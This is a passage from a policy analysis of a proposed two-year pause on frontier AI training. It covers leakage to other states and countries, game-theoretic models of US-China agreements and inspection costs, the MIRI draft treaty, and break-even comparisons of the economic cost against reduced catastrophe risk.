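New York's 2026 pause on building data centres is too recent to measure in the same way, because projects that leave the state will take years to open elsewhere. A high leakage rate seems likely, since developers can look for sites in Pennsylvania or Ohio instead. It is even more likely if a shortage of chips or transformers limits how much the country can build, because equipment that New York doesn't use would go to other states and the national total would hardly change.

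Leakage falls when many regions ban data centres at once. Suppose developers plan one gigawatt in each of a country's ten regions, and any region can take 10% more than planned. If one region bans data centres, the other nine can absorb 0.9 of the displaced gigawatt, so leakage within the country is 90%. If five regions ban them, the remaining five can absorb only 0.5 of the 5 displaced gigawatts, and leakage within the country drops to 10%. Some of the other 4.5 gigawatts would go abroad.

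For this reason, the 40 local votes against data centres in November 2026 could together matter more than New York's pause. They cover only a small part of the country, and developers can build elsewhere. The larger effect may come from places that have not yet voted, if officials there demand better terms or reject projects.

### Moving a building and moving research

If New York bans data centres, a researcher there can still train a model over the internet on chips in Texas. Frontier companies already work far from most of their chips. Such bans affect AI research only if they reduce the total number of chips companies can run, and even then only after several years.

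A limit on research, by contrast, affects data centres that already exist. These cannot move, but a company could try to escape the limit by moving the chips, the staff or the legal home of the project. How easily it could do so depends on the wording of the rule. If a state limits training inside its borders, a company can send the same job to another state in an afternoon. If the limit applies to any developer that sells its models in the state, the company can escape only by giving up its customers there. Much less training would therefore escape California's proposed cap if it applied to developers that sell in the state than if it applied to chips located there.

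When only one company stops, its staff can move to rivals almost as easily as computing jobs can. Many frontier companies have offices within a few miles of each other in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Suppose four equal companies are racing, one stops, and half its researchers join the other three. Each rival then has about 17% more researchers. The formula used earlier for progress in AI software gives research labour a weight of 0.55, so each rival's progress becomes about 9% faster. If the rivals also rent half of the stopped company's research chips, their progress becomes about 17% faster.

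In Gan's model, when one laboratory stops, its rivals cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, which reduces their speed by about 16%. Most of that slowdown would be cancelled if the rivals hired the laboratory's researchers and rented its chips. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to keep its researchers busy with safety work and refuse to rent its chips to competitors, both of which would make stopping more expensive.

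Moving abroad is harder, because researchers need visas and may not want to uproot their families, and a new laboratory needs chips, power and experienced staff. But many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, including a large number in China, and some might return if American companies could not employ them on frontier research for two years. Even a few could matter, because they would bring knowledge of which methods work.

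Capital moves fastest. An investor can sell shares in a company that has paused and buy shares in its rival the same day, and a fund that can't finance a data centre in New York can finance one in Ohio. If one company paused, total US investment and output would therefore barely change, even though the company's shareholders might lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

If all American companies stop while the rest of the world continues, much less of the work can move at first, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But even a low leakage rate can speed up a rival a lot. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and companies in both countries use half for research. If Chinese developers rent a tenth of the 4.5 units that American companies free up, the leakage rate is only 10%, but Chinese research compute rises from 0.5 units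 to 0.95. By Gan's square-root rule, their research becomes about 38% faster.

If the United States paused alone, its government would therefore have to control who rents the freed chips, which would lower the chips' price and increase their owners' losses. The pause would also lose much of its benefit, because Chinese companies could be advancing the frontier by the second year. Americans might then avoid some of the losses from delayed benefits by using Chinese models, but American companies would lose customers they might never win back.

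## Holding an agreement between rival countries

If the United States alone halted frontier training for two years, Chinese developers could pull ahead in that time. A joint halt avoids this, but only if both governments prefer it to racing and each can detect a breach early enough to respond.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a common argument against a moratorium, that a country gains by racing whatever its rival does. It finds that this depends on how much a government fears losing control of AI. In the paper's model, two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is how much better it is to win than to lose. A loss of control does each country harm C. Racing improves a country's odds of winning,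 but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control.

A country keeps to a joint pause if

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. For two equally matched countries in a winner-takes-all race (q = 0.5, W = 1, σ = 0.1), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A government that thinks losing control is three times as bad as winning is good would therefore keep to a joint pause but would not stop alone. Between the thresholds, a joint race is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether the governments trust each other.

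The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit. A wide gap between the countries makes agreement harder. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, the leader prefers a joint pause however small C is, but the follower agrees only if C is above about 3.6.

One objection is that governments act on the perceived cost, even if it differs from the true cost. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the 2023 declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since called the warnings a hoax. The two governments may also disagree about the cost. If Washington put C at 3 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing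 would race, and Washington would race in response. Inspections can't solve that problem, because it comes from their different estimates of C and would remain even if each government knew what the other was doing.

The model also understates the drawbacks of a pause. A country that pauses can still win, with an even chance if an equally matched rival pauses too, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt. The model also leaves out any delay in AI's benefits, and including it would raise the thresholds.

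### How long a leader can afford to stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how quickly a follower reaches a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, then

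months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ = 13.3% and u = 3.9, a follower that was six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. The six and the 12 months are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chooses the other numbers to match them.

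In the full model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, to 27% if both pause for 12 months, and to 7% if both pause for 24 months. A joint pause is attractive mainly because the leader can't safely pause alone for longer than 12 months.

The 7% figure depends on the optimistic assumption that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If instead each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% in a race.

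In the same model, a waiting period on using new AI models for research, similar to the one Amodei proposes, raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% if only the leading country adopts it. The wait slows the leader most near the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and gives a follower without the rule time to catch up.

### What inspections have to achieve

An agreement needs more than a shared preference for stopping, because a secret breach could pay even better. Gan uses these invented payoffs:

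| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In this model, survival is worth 1 to each of two countries. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which goes entirely to one country if only that country advances and is otherwise split equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, so each country's expected payoff from a joint pause is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

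A country that breaks the agreement gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival notices too late and 1.0 if the rival notices in time and restarts. If the rival has a 32% chance of noticing in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Fairly weak inspections are therefore enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

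Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will pay more than that for inspections. In Gan's example, the inspections needed for deterrence cost each country roughly

10.3 ÷ months available to respond

The less thorough inspections cost 0.86 if countries have 12 months to respond, and both countries are still better off than if they raced. With fewer than 6.9 months, the cost exceeds 1.5, and both would rather race. The more thorough inspections, which would let only 10% of breaches succeed, cost 5.2 even with 12 months to respond, so no country in this example would volunteer for them.

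### Why the time to respond shrinks

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more of them to use. The trailing country could therefore catch up faster, even though its visible capability stays the same.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of inspections to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
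| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

In Gan's example of a three-year pause, the cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, about five months before the two-year reference pause would end. The reference pause is still just short enough to hold, provided that both governments believe in its end date, because a follower that starts cheating late cannot catch up before the leader restarts. A follower that starts in month 18 needs another 7.1 months, but the leader restarts after six. No secret programme started from about month 16.5 onwards could catch up in time, and before then inspections still cost less than the gain from cooperating.

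The margin is small, though. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breach, voluntary cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, leaving almost two months unprotected. If the leader needs two months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. Extending the pause would also remove the protection of a fixed end date. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would need much cheaper inspections or some other safeguard.

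Other assumptions move the limit even further:

| Change to Gan's example | Voluntary cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |

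The fourth row suggests that one of the pause's costs also has a benefit. If companies buy fewer chips because they can't use them for research, compute grows more slowly and there is more time to respond. The fifth row is a reason for caution about an agreement between near equals, though China is still far behind the United States in compute.

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the result changes a lot with the risk of catastrophe, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. With the 80% risk from the full model, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart after a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. At that risk, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, each country gains so little from cooperating that cooperation ends almost immediately.

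The model also treats any overtaking as decisive. In its simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting. A breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example in a military crisis. I find the shrinking response time more convincing than any particular date, since it follows directly from the growth of compute.

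### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for an international halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a draft treaty with commentary on each article. The halt would have no end date, and they expect it might last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

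The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the reference pause. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Companies may keep running existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and places it in a monitored facility. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

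**Research.** Countries would stop research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would continue. Scher and colleagues think research bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is necessary, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴. The reference pause restricts research less, because developers below its threshold could continue theirs.

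Countries enforce the agreement first with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, and other members promise not to retaliate.

That threat might work against a small country, but it is hard to believe when one nuclear power makes it against another. The draft also requires the Executive Council to agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so either the United States or China could block such a visit on its own territory. Each would still have resident inspectors at the other's declared data centres, as well as its own intelligence services. If either found a breach, its realistic response would be to resume its own research, as in Gan's model.

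### Who would pay for verification

The draft divides the work but leaves the sums to the Executive Council.

| Part of the agreement | Who pays | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and technical staff | The United States and China, as the first council members | None, the council sets the budget |
| Finding and moving chips | Mostly national governments, which may buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate | None |
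| Research restrictions | Each country's own agency, while developers and researchers lose work | None |
| Enforcement | The countries that act | None |

If the US government took private chips, the Constitution would require it to pay the owners. Most owners would not need payment, because they could keep using their chips to serve customers.

Inspectors would probably be cheap, judging by comparable bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Data centre inspectors would have to be present much more often. If 500 data centres each needed ten resident inspectors at $300,000 a year apiece (all invented figures), the inspectors would cost $1.5 billion a year, or $3 billion over the reference pause. That is about 2% of the middle estimate of lost US output.

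Idle chips could cost far more. Under the draft, chips must stay off unless inspectors can confirm that their owners are using them for permitted work. If the world's AI chips earned $400 billion a year and stayed off for the 120 days of registration, their owners would lose about $130 billion in revenue. Countries could avoid most of this loss by testing the inspection methods before the halt begins.

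Inspectors who can see how a data centre works may also learn commercial or military secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. In the model, inspections initially use up 57% of each country's gain from cooperating. That seems too high for salaries and cameras alone, but it might be realistic if it also included the risk of exposing secrets. In that case, better technology for confirming what a chip is doing without revealing the data would help more than a larger budget.

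### Payments to reluctant countries

Some countries would lose a lot from a pause without having much say in it. Taiwan and South Korea would lose the most relative to income, forgoing about $28 billion and $17 billion of output a year, respectively, in the middle case. Compensating them in full would be a transfer, but someone would still have to finance the $45 billion a year, or $90 billion over the reference pause.

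The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Poorer countries objected to paying for substitutes, so in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra cost of switching. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined, which both soon did. For 2024–2026, donors agreed on $965 million, about $320 million a year.

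Fully compensating Taiwan and South Korea would cost about 140 times as much each year as the fund does, so the fund is a better guide to method than to scale. It pays for specific projects whose costs officials can check, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. A chipmaker's loss is harder to verify because it depends on orders that customers never placed, which the chipmaker has an incentive to exaggerate. Governments could instead pay a fixed sum for each month that a production line stands idle, or guarantee to buy a minimum number of chips. Buying chips, however, would add to the stock of compute that makes a long pause unstable.

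The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The draft agreement similarly includes a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members. Together with compensation, trade restrictions give a reluctant country both a reward for joining and a penalty for refusing.

Payments could also help between the two main rivals. If the leader would win 55% of the control over AI in a race, the follower gains less from an agreement, and voluntary cooperation in Gan's example lasts only until month 10.8. By the same formulas, if the leader paid the follower 4% of its own gain for as long as both complied, cooperation would last until about month 15. It is unclear whether an American president could pay China to stop AI research, though access to chips or lower tariffs might be easier to defend at home than cash.

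Poorer countries could be offered computing power in exchange for taking part in the agreement. At a November summit on AI safety in Barbados, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that can't afford their own, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Chips freed up by a pause could go into these pools.

### Restarting without a sudden jump

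A pause that ends all at once could leave the world with faster AI progress than before. In Gan's models, the race takes 18 months at full speed. After a two-year pause at its start, companies would have 16 times as many chips and do research four times as fast, so the time they need, T, satisfies:

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.46

This gives T ≈ 6.5 months. The pause delays the end of the race by only about a year, and the most dangerous part of the work takes just over a third as long as it otherwise would.

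Ideas that build up during a halt would make the jump afterward larger. Researchers can still think, smaller developers can publish new methods, and work on more efficient inference may also help with training. If better methods tripled what each chip could do, the same work would take about four months. Companies could also go straight to a training run many times larger than any before, skipping the intermediate models from which evaluators would have learned what to look for.

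One remedy is to limit the number of chips. The draft agreement lets the Executive Council cap yearly production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. A cap would also slow Gan's clock, but it would hurt the countries that already lose most and raise the compensation bill.

Alternatively, governments could let companies keep the chips but limit how many they use for research when the pause ends. In the table, the example company used 50% of its compute for research before the pause.

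| Share of compute allowed for research after the pause | Time to do 18 months of work | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 12.5% | 11 months | 17 months |
| 3.1% | 18 months | 24 months |

At a 3.1% share, research resumes exactly where it left off, and customers can use nearly all the chips added in the meantime. A government could start there and raise the share every few months if tests found no serious problems. It could also limit each new training run to, say, three times the size of the largest model that evaluators have already tested. Either rule requires inspectors to continue verification after the pause ends.

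An agreement can set a fixed date for the restart or make it depend on conditions. The draft would keep its restrictions until researchers have a multi-year record of solving AI alignment problems and strong controls on misuse are in place. That ties the halt to its purpose, but people may never agree that the conditions have been met. Because the council decides unanimously, either the United States or China could also block a restart to keep the other from regaining its lead. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, which neither power seems likely to do.

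A fixed end date gives investors and rival governments more certainty, and it removes the incentive to cheat late in the pause. But researchers may have learned too little by then. A sensible compromise would be to set a date on which research resumes gradually unless both governments agree to extend the pause. They should decide on any extension well before that date, because a longer pause would need stronger inspections.

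### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China, the two governments whose agreement is essential, has endorsed a halt. Trump opposes even a slowdown, and the accord he signed with company leaders in September focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, but such cooperation doesn't require anyone to stop training.

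In 2024, the leaders of the two countries reached a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose building on this in stages, starting with declarations and hotlines, followed later by advance notice of large training runs. Lifland names their draft as one of two international deals worth pursuing. The first stages would cost almost nothing and could start without the countries deciding whether to halt AI development.

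France has gathered a smaller group. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as toothless. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call therefore can't hold back a race, though shared testing methods would help inspectors if the larger powers ever reached an agreement.

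On 23 November in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a broader multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries also need common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Even if countries met his deadline, the framework would arrive almost eleven months after the reference pause is supposed to begin.

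## Weighing the cost against the risk avoided

Whether the reference pause is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe and how highly people value that reduction. Economists have a standard way of pricing small changes in the risk of death, which can be used to calculate the smallest reduction that would justify the cost. Estimating how much the pause would actually lower the risk is much harder.

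### The combined cost

The table brings together the estimates for the United States. Only losses marked "counted" go into the totals.

| Effect of the two-year reference pause | Low | Middle | High | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output in 2027 and 2028 | $6 billion | $160 billion | $1.2 trillion | Counted |
| Delayed income from better models | $50 billion | $1.1 trillion | $14 trillion | Counted |
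| **Total lost income** | **$56 billion** | **$1.26 trillion** | **$15.2 trillion** | |
| Delayed health benefits | $30 billion | $0.7 trillion | $9 trillion | Counted |
| **Total with health** | **$90 billion** | **$2 trillion** | **$24 trillion** | |
| Fall in investment | $60 billion | $300 billion | $1.4 trillion | Overlap: the domestic part is in lost output |
| Lost market value | Near zero | $3 trillion | $10 trillion | Overlap with lost income, and partly a transfer to customers |
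| Job-years lost | 14,000 | 380,000 | 2.9 million | Overlap: the wages are in lost output |
| Job-years kept | 20,000 | 140,000 | 2.6 million | Mostly a transfer from employers and customers to workers |
| Cost to public finances | About zero | $58 billion | $530 billion | Overlap with lost income and market value, partly a transfer |

The low and high health figures, like the middle one, are 63% of delayed income. The totals leave out the gain from cheaper inference, which might be worth $50 billion over two years and would lower the middle total by about 4%. They also leave out losses abroad, such as roughly $90 billion of output in Taiwan and South Korea.

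The lost income, divided among about 350 million Americans, comes to $160 a person in the low case, $3,600 in the middle case and $43,000 in the high case. Including health raises the middle figure to $5,600.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. The figure is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of any one person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

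The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000), but a person who died would lose the rest of their life, perhaps 40 years. People could also spread the payments over the one or two decades in which the danger might arrive.

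Spending money on safety doesn't remove the whole risk, so Jones adjusts for how well it works. If s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, the best share satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The value of life here is about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000). If the risk is 1% and the effectiveness is 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So spending nearly 2% of national income would be justified even if the spending were rather ineffective.

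Jones's fuller model assumes diminishing returns to spending. He assumes that half of a 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and below about 0.24% it is zero. He places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

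### The break-even point

A pause is simpler to assess than a spending programme, because it has one overall cost. It pays if:

cut in the risk of death > cost per person ÷ $10 million

In the middle case, the break-even reduction in risk is $3,600 ÷ $10 million, which is 0.00036, or 0.036 percentage points. A pause that lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.964% would break even. Including delayed health benefits raises the threshold to 0.056 points. A comparison that counts the lives a pause might save should also count the lives that might be lost because of it. In the high case, the threshold is 0.43 points, or 0.69 with health benefits included.

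The US response to Covid-19 is a rough comparison. Jones notes that the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At today's incomes, 4% is about $3,400 a person, close to the middle cost of the reference pause. Jones does not claim that the pandemic response was the right size, so the comparison shows only that people have accepted a loss this large before.

A pause can pass the break-even test without being the best policy. If a cap on research compute or more money for safety research achieved the same reduction in risk for $500 a person, a government should choose that instead.

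### Three objections to the method

The risk figures are guesses. Jones's 1% is a benchmark, and the AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10% had no record of past catastrophes to work from. With a break-even point, people don't have to agree on the size of the risk, only on whether the pause would remove enough of it to justify the cost.

| Risk without a pause | Share the pause must remove at $3,600 a person | Share at $43,000 a person |
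|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | Impossible |
| 1% | 3.6% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 2% |

Someone who thinks the risk is below 0.036% should oppose the pause at the middle cost estimate, even if it would eliminate the risk entirely. If the risk is 5%, a very small reduction in it is enough to justify that cost. The objection still has some force because the size of the reduction is as much a guess as the size of the risk.

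The high cost in the right-hand column assumes that AI would add three percentage points to growth every year for ten years. AI that powerful would probably also be more dangerous, so combining the high cost with a 0.1% risk is possible but hard to defend.

A second objection is that values for small risks may not scale up to large ones. People might pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, but few could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a pause is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a person. It matters little for the middle break-even point, which is less than 4 in 10,000, because the risk is small and the sum is affordable.

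The high case is more exposed to this objection. Jones assumes that each dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. By his formula, someone who lives on $56,000 and loses $43,000 in one year suffers about four times as much as the simple calculation implies. If the same loss is spread over ten years, they suffer only about 8% more than the simple calculation implies. The 8% figure is closer for a pause, because most of the loss from delayed benefits comes after 2028 and consists of gains people never receive.

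Two other adjustments matter more in the middle case. A person who faces the danger ten years from now has fewer years left to lose, so Jones lowers the value of a life to about $6.8 million after discounting. This raises the risk reduction needed to justify a $3,600 cost to about 0.053 percentage points. An AI catastrophe also might not kill everyone. If it killed one person in ten, the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by ten times as much, or 0.36 percentage points at the original value of a life.

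The most serious objection is that a pause may not lower the risk at all. If there is an even chance that it does nothing, it has to cut the risk by twice the break-even amount when it does work. If it might also raise the risk, the expected cut is smaller still. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.5 points. The expected cut is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 points, which is still above break-even, but a 20% chance of raising the risk would put it below.

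### How delay could reduce the danger

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the most explicit account of what delay achieves. Like Gan's race between laboratories, it covers 18 months of full-speed development with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here means that people permanently lose control of AI.

The danger in any month comes from two sources. Having a powerful model in use is risky for as long as it runs, and each step to a stronger model brings its own risk. Safety research reduces both:

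monthly danger = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. In Gan's scenario, a month of research using the laboratory's usual 5% of compute reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

Slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. The second rule adds more risk because it slows researchers most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

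By contrast, a 12-month halt at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the laboratory waits with a fairly safe model and then uses its stockpiled chips to get through the dangerous stages faster. The same halt raises the risk if it begins in about month 13 or later. Gan warns that the benefit of an early halt depends on each step being no more dangerous when taken quickly, which people who worry about a rushed restart doubt.

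### Why an early month is worth more

With useful safety research, the value of stopping for a month is roughly:

value = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

At the start, the total danger ahead is 1.386. A month of waiting at the usual safety share adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge and only 0.002 to the danger, so it lowers the total by about 0.117. Later months help less because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and they add more danger because the laboratory is waiting with a more dangerous model. After month 15.9, an extra month does more harm than good.

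This assumes that lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If half of those lessons become useless and research becomes three times as productive with better models, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Even then, the timing matters less than the pause itself. Pausing at the best time leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

### What customers give up

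Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below a monthly ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The ceiling is about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without safety research, the strongest model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months when all compute goes to safety research.

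Gan's proposed policy has two stages. For a year, the laboratory uses every chip for safety research. Then it follows its original development path a year late. By then, that path takes only an eighth of the laboratory's compute, and the rest goes to more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario.

| | Cautious version | Cheapest version |
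|---|---|---|
| Safety productivity the promise requires | 69% of the main scenario | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | 8% | 8% |
| Loss of service value over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Loss over the first two years | 100% | 52% |

Below 57%, no policy can fulfill both promises, and between 57% and 69%, we don't know whether one can. Knowing more about safety productivity is therefore valuable. A regulator who could rule out anything below the main scenario's figure could use the cheapest version and take less than a third as much from customers over five years.

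The five-year losses look small partly because the service would be worth far more in the later years. A business that needs AI in the first two years would still be hurt, since the cautious version would leave it without service for 30 months.

Most of the important inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. As in Gan's race model, the length of the period, the risk at full speed and the productivity of safety research are based on the AI Futures Project's views. Gan chose the compute shares and the even split between the two sources of risk as illustrations.

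### What this implies for the reference pause

The 8% figure does not apply to the reference pause, which keeps customers supplied and doesn't force companies to do more safety research. But Gan's formula for a halt can give a rough idea of the pause's effect if we assume that the two years come at the start of the dangerous period, safety research keeps its usual share of compute, and development afterwards follows its original path.

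| Risk at full speed | Cut if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes | Cut if it is a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 17 points | 2.7 points |
| 5% | 4.3 points | 0.7 points |

Every figure is above the middle break-even point of 0.056, and the smallest roughly matches the high break-even point of 0.69. The figures are probably too optimistic, because the reference pause lets companies restart with all their chips, which leaves less time for safety research in the stages that follow. They also don't cover a halt that begins years before dangerous models arrive. Still, the middle cost is low enough that modest progress would justify it, so the main doubt about the pause is whether safety researchers would use the time well.

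### Bostrom's case against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that delay itself leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately then lengthens the average life if:

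(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any chance below about 97%. Delay is usually an option too, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
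| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A two-year wait is reasonable in this model when the risk is at least 20% and researchers make rapid progress in reducing it. The best wait is longer if people care less about distant years. With a 3% discount rate, for example, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

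Bostrom would also pause later. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the dangerous AI itself, so he recommends moving quickly until it exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely. Gan's baseline favours an early halt because it assumes that safety lessons from today's models will keep protecting people from later ones. The two therefore disagree mainly about how useful today's models are for safety research. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether methods developed on old models still work on new ones.

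Bostrom's assumptions require a much larger reduction in risk than the dollar calculation does. He represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so about 5% of people die during a two-year delay. To lengthen the average life, the delay would have to cut a 20% risk by about 4 percentage points, more than 100 times the $3,600 break-even point.

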